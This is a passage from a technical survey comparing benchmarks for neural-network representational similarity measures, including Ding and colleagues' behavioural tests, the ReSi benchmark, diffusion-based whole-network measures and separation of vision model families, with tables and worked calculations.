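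Ding and colleagues computed the representations on ordinary MNLI sentences, not HANS examples. The distances still correlated with HANS accuracy, with an average rho of 0.462 for CKA, 0.551 for Procrustes distance and 0.568 for PWCCA. The networks' representations of ordinary text therefore partly reflected the differences between them that affected their answers on HANS.

PWCCA failed the seed test because it was highly sensitive to the seed, but it scores highest of the three measures when the seed affects behaviour. This contradicts the premise that a good measure should always ignore the seed.

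The seed test compares models pretrained from different seeds, while the HANS models all start from the same pretrained weights and differ in their fine-tuning seed. The HANS results show that a seed can matter, but PWCCA's success there does not show that it is right to place separately pretrained models so far apart. PWCCA has the lowest score of the three measures on the layer-depth benchmark and on both language stress tests, all of which vary the pretraining seed.

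The result also depends on the layer:

| BERT layer | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.361 | 0.405 |
| 6 | 0.629 | 0.641 | 0.621 |
| 7 | 0.647 | 0.658 | 0.647 |
| 9 | 0.589 | 0.419 | 0.641 |
| 12 | 0.465 | 0.192 | 0.574 |

CKA is slightly ahead in layers 6 and 7, and its low average comes largely from the later layers. Ding and colleagues used a bootstrap to check whether such differences could be due to the particular sample of models. They drew 100 models at random with replacement from the original 100, recomputed all the correlations, and repeated this 2,000 times. They counted a difference between two measures as significant if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. In layers 8 to 12, PWCCA was significantly better than Procrustes distance, which was significantly better than CKA. In the earlier layers, only some differences were significant.

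Even with PWCCA's average of 0.568, the ranking by distance accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ranking by HANS accuracy (0.568² ≈ 0.32). PWCCA's weighting did not help on this benchmark, since plain mean CCA averages 0.581 over the same 12 layers. On the deletion benchmark, however, mean CCA does much worse than PWCCA, scoring 0.753 against 0.870.

### How strongly the results favour Procrustes distance

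Procrustes distance has the highest average on the language tasks, 0.580, compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. These differences are small and depend on which tasks the average includes. Without the deletion benchmark, Procrustes distance averages 0.523 and CKA 0.518. Without HANS as well, CKA has the higher average, 0.533 against 0.517.

The order of CKA and PWCCA also depends on how one counts tasks that share the same networks. The language average weights all six rows equally, so the layer-depth benchmark and the stress tests each count twice. Weighting the four benchmarks equally instead raises the average for Procrustes distance to 0.611 and puts PWCCA second with 0.588 and CKA third with 0.570.

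Consistency is a better argument for Procrustes distance than its average score. It scores highest in only one of the six language rows, Antonymy, but it never comes last. It trails the leading measure by at most 0.051, while CKA trails by up to 0.119 and PWCCA by up to 0.113. Procrustes distance is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who does not know in advance whether the important differences lie in strong or weak components. The pattern fits the singular-value analysis, in which Procrustes distance gives weak components more weight than CKA does and less than PWCCA does.

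Ding and colleagues did not compute confidence intervals for the averages. They tested the differences between measures only on HANS, where PWCCA beats Procrustes distance in the later layers. On vision, CKA has a slightly higher average. The results show that Procrustes distance deserved more attention than it had received, but not that it is the best measure in general.

Klabunde and colleagues report that GULP, a later measure based on regularised linear prediction, performed about as well on this protocol as CKA and Procrustes distance, provided that researchers chose its penalty well.

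### Objections to using behaviour as the standard

Even if behaviour decides which similarity measure is right, the measures could still be useful, because one that compares whole representations could reveal a difference that nobody has yet thought to test. Feng and colleagues (2020) came close to comparing behaviour directly instead. They defined the dissimilarity of two representations as their difference in accuracy on a handful of probing tasks. Ding and colleagues reply that a few probes may miss important differences. They found that representations with similar probing accuracy on ordinary data often belong to models with very different out-of-distribution accuracy.

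More recent work gives further reasons to distinguish behaviour from representation. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* shows that researchers can successfully stitch models trained for different tasks, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers, so representations can agree in function while carrying different information. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) mathematically separates functional from representational similarity in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear steps between them.

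Benchmarks that rank-correlate a measure's distances with gaps in accuracy can penalise a measure for being correct. Suppose that two networks are equally accurate but represent their inputs very differently. A measure that correctly assigns them a large distance will have a lower rank correlation, because the accuracy gap is zero. The benchmarks therefore test whether distance is a useful proxy for a particular kind of performance, but not whether a measure describes representations correctly when performance stays the same.

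A measure might score well because it mostly reflects competence at the task. *Dogs aren't Cars* argues that CKA does this when the inputs span many categories, because differences between categories then dominate the score. Restricting the images to dog breeds removes that signal and reveals disagreements within the category. Sensitivity to shared competence is useful for predicting accuracy but misleading for judging whether two networks represent dogs in the same way.

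Accuracy can also hide differences in behaviour. Two models can each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly but fail on different ones. Their accuracy gap is 0, although exactly one of them is right on as many as 20 questions. In general, if the reference has accuracy $a$ and another model has accuracy $b \le a$, the share of questions that exactly one of them answers correctly lies between

$$a - b \quad\text{and}\quad \min(a + b,\; 2 - a - b).$$

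Choosing the most accurate model as the reference helps because it limits how much the two models' errors can differ. Models with accuracies of 95% and 85% must disagree on between 10% and 20% of examples, so the 10-point accuracy gap is a fair guide to how often they disagree. The gap is much less informative on HANS, where even the best model gets only about 60%. A second model with 30% accuracy could disagree with it on anywhere from 30% to 90% of examples.

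Later benchmarks avoid this problem by comparing answers to individual inputs. *Quantifying Task-relevant Similarities in Representations Using Decision Variable Correlations* uses a related method to compare image classifiers with recordings from monkey brains. The method decodes a decision about each image from each system's internal activity, then correlates the decisions image by image. The correlation between classifiers and monkeys falls as the classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet rises.

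The 30,480 examples are also far from independent. They come from about 310 networks: ten pretrained BERT base models, 100 fine-tuned BERT base models, 100 BERT medium models and 100 ResNets. The CIFAR-10C benchmark accounts for 87% of the examples, but it has only 1,400 representations, each counted once per corruption. The 120 representations in the language layer-depth benchmark come from just ten networks, and the layers of each network were trained together.

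Ding and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and therefore did not run the bootstrap on the layer-depth and deletion benchmarks. Ordinary significance tests would be invalid there because they assume independent examples. For the Numerical stress test, Ding and colleagues argue that accounting for the shared pretraining seeds would tend to raise the p-values, so the non-significant correlations would stay non-significant.

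The distances in a set are also dependent because they are all measured from the same reference representation. If the reference network is unusual, it affects every distance. The HANS bootstrap partly accounts for this because the reference can change between draws. Each draw samples 100 models with replacement and uses the best of them as the reference, and any particular model is left out about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). The other benchmarks have no such check.

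The networks and tasks also cover only a small part of what researchers compare. All the language models belong to the BERT family, all the vision models are ResNet-14, and no benchmark compares different architectures. A measure's rank correlation could also change if one computed the distances on different sentences or images. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, point out that researchers usually measure similarity on individual datasets and that the results may differ between datasets.

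Ding and colleagues accept that their selection of benchmarks is narrow and propose adding more, which could vary the amount of training data, compare real with shuffled labels, or include different architectures. They describe the approach as a "counter-audit", in which researchers use models with known differences to test the interpretability tools they normally use to audit models. For instance, researchers could build a model with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it misclassify certain inputs, and check whether a tool that explains predictions reveals it.

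### Testing measures by ablation

Probing accuracy is also limited because a classifier may use information that the network itself ignores. In *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) address this by switching off groups of neurons (ablation) and observing the effect. They compare how well similarity measures track the resulting changes in the network's own performance and in what a linear decoder can recover from the layer.

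The outcomes can differ. Suppose a layer has two identical neurons that distinguish cats from dogs, and the rest of the network uses only the first. Switching off the first neuron reduces the network's accuracy to chance, but a newly trained probe can still classify perfectly using the second. Switching off only the second neuron affects neither outcome. If a third neuron encodes colour and the network never uses it, switching it off makes colour impossible to decode but doesn't change how well the network classifies animals.

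| Neuron switched off | Network's accuracy on species | Probe's accuracy on species | Probe's accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| First species neuron | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Second species neuron | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Colour neuron | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The first and second species neurons have identical activations, so removing either one leaves the same geometry and gives the same Procrustes distance, CKA and CCA scores. All three measures are calculated without the weights of the next layer, so they can't show which neuron the network uses.

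Hayne and colleagues find that every measure they test is more sensitive to decodable information than to the network's performance. On average, Procrustes distance and CKA do better than regularised versions of CCA, but their advantage shrinks when the standard is the network's own performance. Regularisation limits the influence of weak directions and makes CCA usable on layers with more neurons than inputs, where the 2021 benchmarks had to omit PWCCA.

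These findings are a reason for caution about the highest scores in the 2021 benchmarks, because the correlations above 0.75 all come from probing accuracy. When Ding and colleagues used the accuracy of whole networks instead, no measure averaged more than 0.6 across the layers. The two groups of benchmarks differ in their networks and in how much accuracy varies, so the comparison alone is not enough to conclude that probing caused the higher scores. The ablation experiments isolate the difference better because they compare both outcomes under the same kind of intervention.

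Ablation also has limits as a standard. Leavitt and Morcos note that it only shows how a network performs after losing a neuron that was present throughout training. The network might have performed just as well if it had been trained without that neuron. A large drop in accuracy therefore shows that the trained network depends on the removed neurons, which is what matters when comparing two trained networks, but it does not show that the task requires them.

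## The ReSi benchmark: six tests of 24 measures

Researchers can also fix in advance which representations count as similar by training networks in different ways. ReSi, a benchmark that Klabunde and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2025, combines this approach with tests based on behaviour. It applies six tests to 24 similarity measures, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets. Seven of the architectures are image classifiers, three are language models, and four are graph neural networks, which process linked items, such as papers that cite one another.

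The 24 measures include CKA, RSA, SVCCA, PWCCA, linear regression, GULP, nearest-neighbour overlap and several forms of Procrustes distance. Some less familiar measures use topology to compare the overall shape of two clouds of points, for instance how the points join into clusters. Others reduce each representation to a single descriptive statistic, such as the length of its average row, and take the difference.

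### Grounding by prediction and by design

Klabunde and colleagues call the behavioural standard "grounding by prediction". If two models produce different outputs, a measure should show that their representations differ. Researchers don't need to know what caused the difference in outputs, though it may come only from the final classifier rather than the representations.

Grounding by design starts from groups of networks that differ in some known way, such as whether their training labels were correct or random. Networks in the same group should be more similar to one another than to networks in other groups. The layer-matching test of 2019 also works this way, since layers in the same position form a group. Researchers have to specify only which pairs should be more similar, not the score each pair should get. The conclusion holds only if the representations do fall into the expected groups.

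| Test | Grounding | What Klabunde and colleagues compare | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Prediction | Ten networks that differ only in their seed | Larger distances where accuracies differ more |
| Output difference | Prediction | The same ten networks | Larger distances where individual predictions differ more |
| Label randomisation | Design | Groups of five, with different shares of random training labels | Higher similarity within groups |
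| Shortcut features | Design | Groups of five, with hints that reveal the label at different rates | Higher similarity within groups |
| Augmentation | Design | Groups of five, with different amounts of altered training data | Higher similarity within groups |
| Layer order | Design | Layers of one network | Lower similarity between more distant layers |

All the tests use the last hidden layer, except for the test of layer order.

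### How the tests work

The accuracy test roughly follows the 2021 procedure of Ding and colleagues, but it uses every pair of networks instead of measuring all distances from the most accurate one. Ten networks form 45 pairs, and the score is Spearman's rho between the distances and the accuracy gaps. Two weak networks can have equal accuracy but make different mistakes. The 2021 procedure was designed to reduce this problem, and using every pair brings it back.

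The output test addresses this by comparing predictions input by input. One version uses the disagreement rate,

$$\Delta_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\hat y_i \neq \hat y'_i],$$

which is the share of the $n$ inputs for which the two networks predict different classes $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y'_i$. The other uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the full probabilities that the networks assign to the classes. It averages the two sets of probabilities and measures how far each set is from that average. Suppose that one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, with "dog" as the only alternative. Both predict "cat", so the disagreement is zero, but the divergence is about 0.06 (using natural logarithms).

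For label randomisation, Klabunde and colleagues train some networks on correct labels and others on labels that are partly or wholly random. A network can only memorise random labels, so it should learn a different representation.

The shortcut test adds a hint to each training input. In images, the hint is a small dot whose colour can identify the class. For the text models, BERT and its smaller relative ALBERT, it is a special token at the start of the text. In graphs, it is a code for the label, attached to each point. The groups of networks differ in how often the hint is correct during training. All the networks then process the same test inputs with random hints, so those that rely on the hint should be distinguishable from the rest.

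The augmentation test uses networks trained on data altered by different amounts. The alterations include adding noise to images, deleting, swapping or replacing words, and temporarily removing links from a graph. The test compares the networks' representations of unaltered test data, which should be similar for networks trained with similar amounts of alteration.

The layer-order test applies the following rule to a measure $m$ for which higher values mean greater similarity, where $X^{(i)}$ is the representation at layer $i$:

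$$m(X^{(i)}, X^{(l)}) \le m(X^{(j)}, X^{(k)}) \quad\text{whenever } i \le j < k \le l .$$

For example, layers 1 and 4 must not be more similar to each other than layers 2 and 3, which lie between them. The rule doesn't apply to comparing layers 1 and 2 with layers 3 and 4, because neither pair lies inside the other. Since all the layers come from one network, the test doesn't rely on different seeds producing corresponding layers.

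### Scoring groups of networks

The three group tests use two scores, which a small invented example can illustrate. Networks C1 and C2 have correct training labels, and R1 and R2 have random ones. A measure gives the six pairs these similarities:

| Pair | Same group? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | Yes | 0.9 |
| C1 and R1 | No | 0.6 |
| R1 and R2 | Yes | 0.5 |
| C2 and R1 | No | 0.4 |
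| C1 and R2 | No | 0.3 |
| C2 and R2 | No | 0.2 |

The conformity rate is the fraction of comparisons in which a network is more similar to the other member of its group than to an outsider. Four networks with two outsiders each give eight comparisons. Only one fails, because R1 is more similar to C1 than to R2, so the rate is 7/8, or 87.5%.

The conformity rate can depend on how many pairs are within groups and how many are between groups, so Klabunde and colleagues also compute the area under the precision-recall curve. Going down the list from the most similar pair to the least, precision is the share of pairs so far that come from the same group, and recall is the share of all same-group pairs found so far. The area is 1 if all same-group pairs come before all between-group pairs. A common way to calculate it is to average the precision at each same-group pair. In the example, the precision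 is 1 at the first pair and 2/3 at the third, which gives about 0.83.

A random ordering would give an area roughly equal to the share of same-group pairs. Three groups of five networks form 105 pairs, of which 30 lie within a group, so the chance level is about 0.29. With two groups of five, 20 of the 45 pairs lie within a group, and the chance level is about 0.44. An area of 0.4 is therefore somewhat better than chance with three groups and slightly worse with two.

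### No measure leads in every domain

Klabunde and colleagues rank the measures for every combination of test, dataset and architecture, then aggregate the ranks within each domain. CKA ranks first in language, eighth in vision and eleventh in graphs. Nearest-neighbour overlap, which they call Jaccard similarity and compute with ten neighbours, ranks first in vision, although researchers had rarely used it there. Procrustes distance ranks in the top half in all three domains. RSA and SVCCA are popular but don't generally stand out.

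The table gives results for one network in each domain. The graph network is GraphSAGE, which uses word-based descriptions of Flickr photos and the links between the photos to predict classes derived from their tags. The language model is BERT on the SST-2 film reviews, and the image classifier is ResNet18 on 100 classes from ImageNet. Scores for the accuracy, output and layer order tests are Spearman correlations, and the output test uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure the difference between outputs. The other scores are areas under the precision-recall curve. The chance levels are calculated from the number of groups.

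| Test | Domain | Chance | PWCCA | CKA | Procrustes | Procrustes, unscaled | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Graph | 0 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.06 | 0.28 |
| | Language | 0 | −0.33 | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| | Vision | 0 | −0.02 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Output difference | Graph | 0 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.63 | −0.18 | 0.42 |
| | Language | 0 | −0.32 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
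| | Vision | 0 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Label randomisation | Graph | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| | Language | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| | Vision | 0.29 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Shortcut features | Graph | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| | Language | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| | Vision | 0.29 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
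| Augmentation | Graph | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| | Language | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| | Vision | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Layer order | Graph | 0 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| | Language | 0 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| | Vision | 0 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

PWCCA orders the layers of GraphSAGE and BERT perfectly but scores only 0.11 on the layers of ResNet18. On label randomisation in vision, CKA separates the groups perfectly, while Procrustes distance scores 0.72. Procrustes distance does slightly better than CKA at ordering the layers of both GraphSAGE and BERT.

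Results also vary within a domain. In the label randomisation test, CKA scores 1.00 with all three graph architectures on a large citation network, but only 0.42 or 0.43 with the same architectures on Cora, a much smaller citation network.

CKA ranks first overall in the language domain, although it doesn't dominate individual tests. On BERT with SST-2, it isn't the best measure in any of the six tests, but in four of them it is close to the leaders or clearly above chance. Consistent measures like this do well in an aggregate rank. The aggregate also gives the six tests fixed weights, which may not suit a researcher who wants to detect shortcuts and doesn't need a measure that orders layers well.

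Klabunde and colleagues recommend measures based on nearest neighbours for graphs, CKA or distance correlation for language, and neighbour overlap for vision. Distance correlation resembles CKA but uses the distances between inputs instead of their inner products. For someone who cares mainly about output differences, they still recommend neighbour overlap for vision and distance correlation for language, but RSA for graphs. More generally, they want researchers to choose a measure that suits their task and explain the choice.

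The layer-order scores in vision need particular caution because Klabunde and colleagues did not give every measure the same data. They used only the last six layers and shrank each channel to 7 × 7 positions. For most measures, they treated every position in every channel as a separate neuron. For measures that need more inputs than neurons, such as PWCCA, they instead treated each position as a separate input and kept only every 49th input. They call this treatment suboptimal but attribute the problem to the measures' limitations. PWCCA's score of 0.11 may therefore partly reflect this conversion.

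### Measures that order pairs alike

ReSi also includes the angular shape metric of Williams and colleagues, and its scores are the same as those of Procrustes distance in all 18 rows of the table. A short calculation explains why. Centre both representations and scale them to unit norm, and let $s$ be the inner product of the two matrices after the best rotation or reflection. Then

$$d_{\text{Proc}}^2 = 1 + 1 - 2s = 2 - 2s, \qquad \theta = \arccos s .$$

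Substituting $s = \cos\theta$ gives

$$d_{\text{Proc}} = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta} = 2\sin(\theta/2),$$

which rises steadily as the angle $\theta$ goes from 0° to 180°. For the cats and dogs, $s$ is 0.8, so the angle is 36.9° and the distance is 0.63. Any pair with a larger angle also has a larger distance.

Spearman's rho, the conformity rate and the area under the precision-recall curve all depend only on the order of the pairs, so two measures that always produce the same order get the same scores, even if their values mean different things.

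The same reasoning applies approximately to GULP and the eigenspace overlap score. Klabunde and colleagues set GULP's penalty to zero. For two layers with $p$ neurons each and full rank, its squared distance is then

$$2p - 2\sum_i \rho_i^2 ,$$

where $\rho_i$ are the canonical correlations. The eigenspace overlap score is the sum of the same squared correlations divided by $p$, apart from differences in centring. The two measures accordingly score within 0.01 of each other in all six tests on GraphSAGE. These results say little about GULP as its inventors intended it, because the penalty is what makes it give less weight to weak directions.

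Near-duplicate measures also affect the aggregate ranks. Tied measures all receive the best rank in their group, so if Procrustes distance and the angular shape metric share first place, the next measure is third. Removing either would move that measure up to second without changing its scores.

### The effect of scaling

The two Procrustes columns in the table differ only in preprocessing. Both versions centre the data, but the unscaled version keeps the original size of the activations. If the norms are $a$ and $b$, its squared distance is

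$$a^2 + b^2 - 2ab\,s .$$

Two representations with the same shape have $s = 1$, so their unscaled distance is $|a - b|$. If their norms are 10 and 20, the unscaled distance is 10 and the scaled distance is 0.

Leaving out the scaling raises the label-randomisation score on BERT from 0.49 to 0.86, but lowers the correlation with output differences on GraphSAGE from 0.63 to −0.18. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the size of activations may carry meaning where scaling consistently makes results worse. In other cases, size may only add noise. Scaling therefore builds in an assumption about which representations are equivalent, as an invariance does.

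Some of the information about memorisation is available without matching inputs across networks. Concentricity is the average cosine similarity between each input's representation and the mean representation. The difference in concentricity between two networks scores 0.96 on label randomisation in BERT, compared with 0.59 for CKA. Shuffling one network's inputs wouldn't change this difference, so it can't show whether two networks represent a particular sentence alike. A measure can therefore recover the intended groups by detecting only a general side effect of training.

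### Whether the groups are as similar as assumed

Changing the training data doesn't guarantee a corresponding change in the last layer. BERT, for example, was so robust to ordinary typos and synonyms that Klabunde and colleagues had to use more aggressive alterations. They checked whether each group of networks had a distinct accuracy and removed groups that overlapped. For label randomisation in vision, they kept the networks with 0%, 50% and 75% random labels. They left both vision Transformers out of the augmentation test because the groups didn't separate.

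This check makes it more likely that the groups differ, but it also means that they differ in accuracy, because networks that depend on coloured dots are less accurate when the dots become random. A measure might then separate the groups because it reflects general competence, without responding specifically to the shortcut.

Requiring networks within a group to be similar is harder to justify when the labels are random. In the graph experiments, each seed also produced different random labels, so networks in the same group memorised different labels. Morcos and colleagues had found that even networks that memorised the same random labels were less alike in their later layers than networks trained on correct labels.

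Suppose a measure places five networks trained on correct labels close together and five trained on random labels far from everything, including one another. If the random-label pairs are the least similar, every comparison starting from a correct-label network succeeds and every comparison starting from a random-label network fails. The conformity rate is then 50%, even though the measure may have described the networks correctly. The area is about 0.69, well above the chance level of 0.44. A similar pattern appears on Cora, where CKA's conformity rate is only 51% to 55% in the three cases above, while its area is above chance.

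Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully control what a network learns and that two networks with identical behaviour may work differently inside. They argue that the tests still show whether a measure can recover the intended difference from representations alone. This supports using ReSi to choose a measure for detecting shortcuts or memorisation, but gives weaker support for treating the grouping as the true similarity between the networks.

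They defend the use of last layers on similar grounds. The network's predictions come directly from the last layer, so accuracy can reveal whether a shortcut has affected it. This check doesn't work for earlier layers, so they suggest training probes on those layers and testing whether the probes behave like the full network. Until someone does this, the rankings apply mainly to last layers, although researchers often use similarity measures to study earlier ones.

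### How much the correlations can support

In the two tests grounded by prediction, the 45 pairs are not independent because they come from only ten networks. Each network appears in nine pairs, so one unusual network affects a fifth of them. A permutation test that reassigned the accuracies among the ten networks would account for this because it keeps each network's distances together.

The reported significance levels appear to be calculated as if the scores were independent. In the output test on ResNet18, the correlation of 0.21 for linear regression is marked as significant, but the larger correlation of 0.24 for Procrustes distance is not. This is probably because linear regression depends on direction and gives two scores for each pair of networks, which doubles the number of scores without adding any networks.

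Across all the graph networks, 34 of the 239 correlations with accuracy differences reach the 5% significance level, compared with about 12 expected by chance if the scores were independent. Twelve of the 34 are negative, meaning networks placed further apart tended to have more similar accuracies.

Klabunde and colleagues varied only the seed in these tests to avoid other causes of difference, but networks that differ only in seed can have very similar accuracies, which leaves little variation to detect. None of the 24 measures scores above 0.42 on the accuracy test for the three networks shown above. A small difference between two measures on this test is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

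### Diffusion geometry and whole-network comparison

*From Layers to Networks* (Khandaita and Gerken, May 2026) uses both ReSi and the 2021 benchmark to argue for new measures based on diffusion geometry, which describes data by a random walk between inputs that is more likely to move to similar ones. Its main innovation is combining several layers into one comparison of whole networks.

They start with the centred table $K$ of similarities between $n$ inputs, the same table that CKA uses, and convert it into transition probabilities:

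$$P = \frac{1}{n}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T} + \alpha K, \qquad \alpha = \min_{K_{ij}\ne 0}\frac{1}{n|K_{ij}|} .$$

The first term gives every input the same probability. The second raises the probability of moving to similar inputs and lowers it for dissimilar ones, with $\alpha$ as large as possible without making any probability negative. In network A of the cats and dogs example, the black cat's inner products with itself, the white cat, the black dog and the white dog are 5, 3, −3 and −5, so $\alpha$ is 1/20. A walk at the black cat stays there with probability 0.5 and moves to the other three with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0. Centring $P$ removes the first term, and the factor $\alpha$ doesn't affect CKA, so CKA computed from these probabilities has the same value as before.

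The simplest new measure applies CKA to several steps of the walk. Because the rows and columns of $K$ sum to zero, the first term doesn't mix with the second, and $t$ steps give

$$P^t = \frac{1}{n}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T} + \alpha^t K^t .$$

In network A, one step multiplies the species pattern by 0.8 and the colour pattern by 0.2. Two steps multiply them by 0.64 and 0.04. The multipliers are reversed in network B, so CKA falls from 0.47 after one step to 0.12 after two. Extra steps therefore make CKA depend even more on the strongest directions. Khandaita and Gerken's multi-scale measure is a weighted average of the ordinary score and the two-step score, with twice the weight on the ordinary score.

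To compare whole networks, they compute $P$ for several layers of each network, multiply each network's matrices, and apply CKA to the two products. They call this AD-CKA, for alternating diffusion, and define AD-DistCorr similarly from distance correlation. A pattern has to be present in all the chosen layers to remain in the product. If one layer of a network were matrix A and another were matrix B, species and colour would both have a multiplier of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so they would count equally.

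The original theory of alternating diffusion assumes that each view of the data adds its own independent noise. Khandaita and Gerken recognise that this is an idealisation for neural networks, because each layer is computed from earlier ones. They use at most eight layers because long products lose information. After eight layers like A, the multiplier for colour would be about 0.000003.

The table compares their whole-network measures with CKA and with the best of the 24 original measures on ReSi.

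| Test and network | CKA | Best of the 24 | AD-CKA | AD-DistCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, BERT on SST-2 | −0.06 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy, SmolLM2 on SST-2 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Output, SmolLM2 on SST-2 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Output, BERT on SST-2 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy, ALBERT on SST-2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy, BERT on MNLI | 0.18 | 0.32 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
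| Accuracy, VGG11 on ImageNet100 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Accuracy, ResNet18 on ImageNet100 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy, ViT-B/32 on ImageNet100 | −0.26 | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.28 |

The clearest gain is on the output test with SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, where AD-DistCorr scores 0.74 and the best earlier measure scores 0.57. The advantage doesn't extend to all language models or datasets. On BERT, AD-CKA has the highest accuracy correlation for film reviews but a slightly negative one for MNLI sentence pairs. On ResNet18, the multi-scale version of CKA has the best score, 0.38, but ordinary CKA scores 0.36. With 45 dependent pairs, such a small improvement could easily be due to the choice of networks.

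The choice of layers also gives the new measures an advantage. For BERT, Khandaita and Gerken use layers 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 in the accuracy test but only 11 and 12 in the output test. For SmolLM2, they use 17, 21 and 24 for accuracy and 21 to 24 for output. They interpret this pattern as a property of language models, in which broad coverage of the layers helps predict accuracy and late layers help predict individual outputs. But they don't report choosing the layers on a separate set of networks, so the choice may be partly tailored to the ten networks in each test.

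AD-CKA avoids this problem on the 2021 challenge set of 100 BERT medium models because it uses all eight layers. Its Spearman's rho is 0.41 on Antonymy, compared with 0.24 for Procrustes distance, the best of the original three measures. On Numerical, its rho is 0.20, compared with 0.12 for CKA. Khandaita and Gerken's results table labels these values as Kendall's tau, but the original scores show that the two column headings are swapped.

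The comparison also changes what the benchmark measures. Ding and colleagues computed a correlation for each layer and averaged the eight results, while Khandaita and Gerken combine the layers first and compute one correlation. On Numerical, ordinary CKA scored 0.26 in layer 6 alone, higher than AD-CKA's score for the whole network, though choosing that layer after seeing the results would favour CKA. On ReSi, the original measures use only the last layer, but Khandaita and Gerken consider their comparison fair because the models, data and scoring remain the same. Averaging ordinary CKA over the same layers before computing the correlation would show how much of the gain comes from alternating diffusion rather than from using more of the network.

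## Benchmarks that ask a measure to tell known models apart

In ReSi, Klabunde and colleagues created groups of networks by altering the training data. Other benchmarks use published models whose architecture and training method are known. Some of these test whether a measure separates different kinds of model, while others treat one model as unknown and test whether the measure can identify it.

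### Separating families of vision models

In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested how well similarity measures separate six families of image models. All 35 models were trained on ImageNet-1k.

| Family | Models | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised convolutional networks | 14 | AlexNet, eight versions of VGG and five ResNets |
| Supervised Vision Transformers | 4 | ViT-S/16, ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16 |
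| ConvNeXt | 4 | Convolutional networks with features borrowed from Transformers |
| Swin | 4 | Transformers that, like convolutional networks, focus on local regions |
| Self-supervised convolutional networks | 4 | ResNet-50 trained without labels by four methods |
| Self-supervised Vision Transformers | 5 | Trained without labels |

The study compared the layers just before the output, using 50 images from each of the 1,000 classes. Its four measures were RSA, a Procrustes score, linear predictivity and soft matching. The Procrustes score is the correlation between two representations after the rotation that best aligns them. Linear predictivity uses linear regression to predict one representation's activations from the other's, and reports the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Soft matching pairs individual neurons, but lets a neuron divide its weight among several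 partners so that layers of different widths can be compared.

### Three ways to score separation

Suppose that a measure gives these similarities for three convolutional networks (C1 to C3) and two Transformers (T1 and T2):

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | – | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C2 | 0.90 | – | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| C3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | – | 0.75 | 0.60 |

D-prime comes from signal detection theory. It divides the difference between the average similarity within a family and the average similarity between families by the typical spread of the two sets:

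$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{within}} - \mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}})}} .$$

The three similarities within the convolutional family have a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.0067. The six similarities between families have a mean of 0.55 and a variance of 0.015. D-prime is therefore 0.25/0.104, or about 2.4.

The silhouette coefficient uses distances, here 1 minus the similarity. For each model $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its family and $b(i)$ its average distance to the other family. Then

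$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i), b(i)\}} .$$

For C1, $a$ is 0.15 and $b$ is 0.45, so the coefficient is 0.67. It is 0.65 for C2 but only 0.23 for C3, whose distance to T1 equals its average distance to the other models in its own family. The average is 0.52. A negative coefficient would mean that a model is closer to the other family than to its own.

ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen within-family pair is more similar than a randomly chosen between-family pair. The example has 3 × 6 = 18 comparisons. Only one fails, because C2 and C3 have a similarity of 0.70 while C3 and T1 have 0.75. The area is therefore 17/18, or 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

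For d-prime and the silhouette coefficient, Wu and colleagues repeat the calculation from the other family's side and average the two results.

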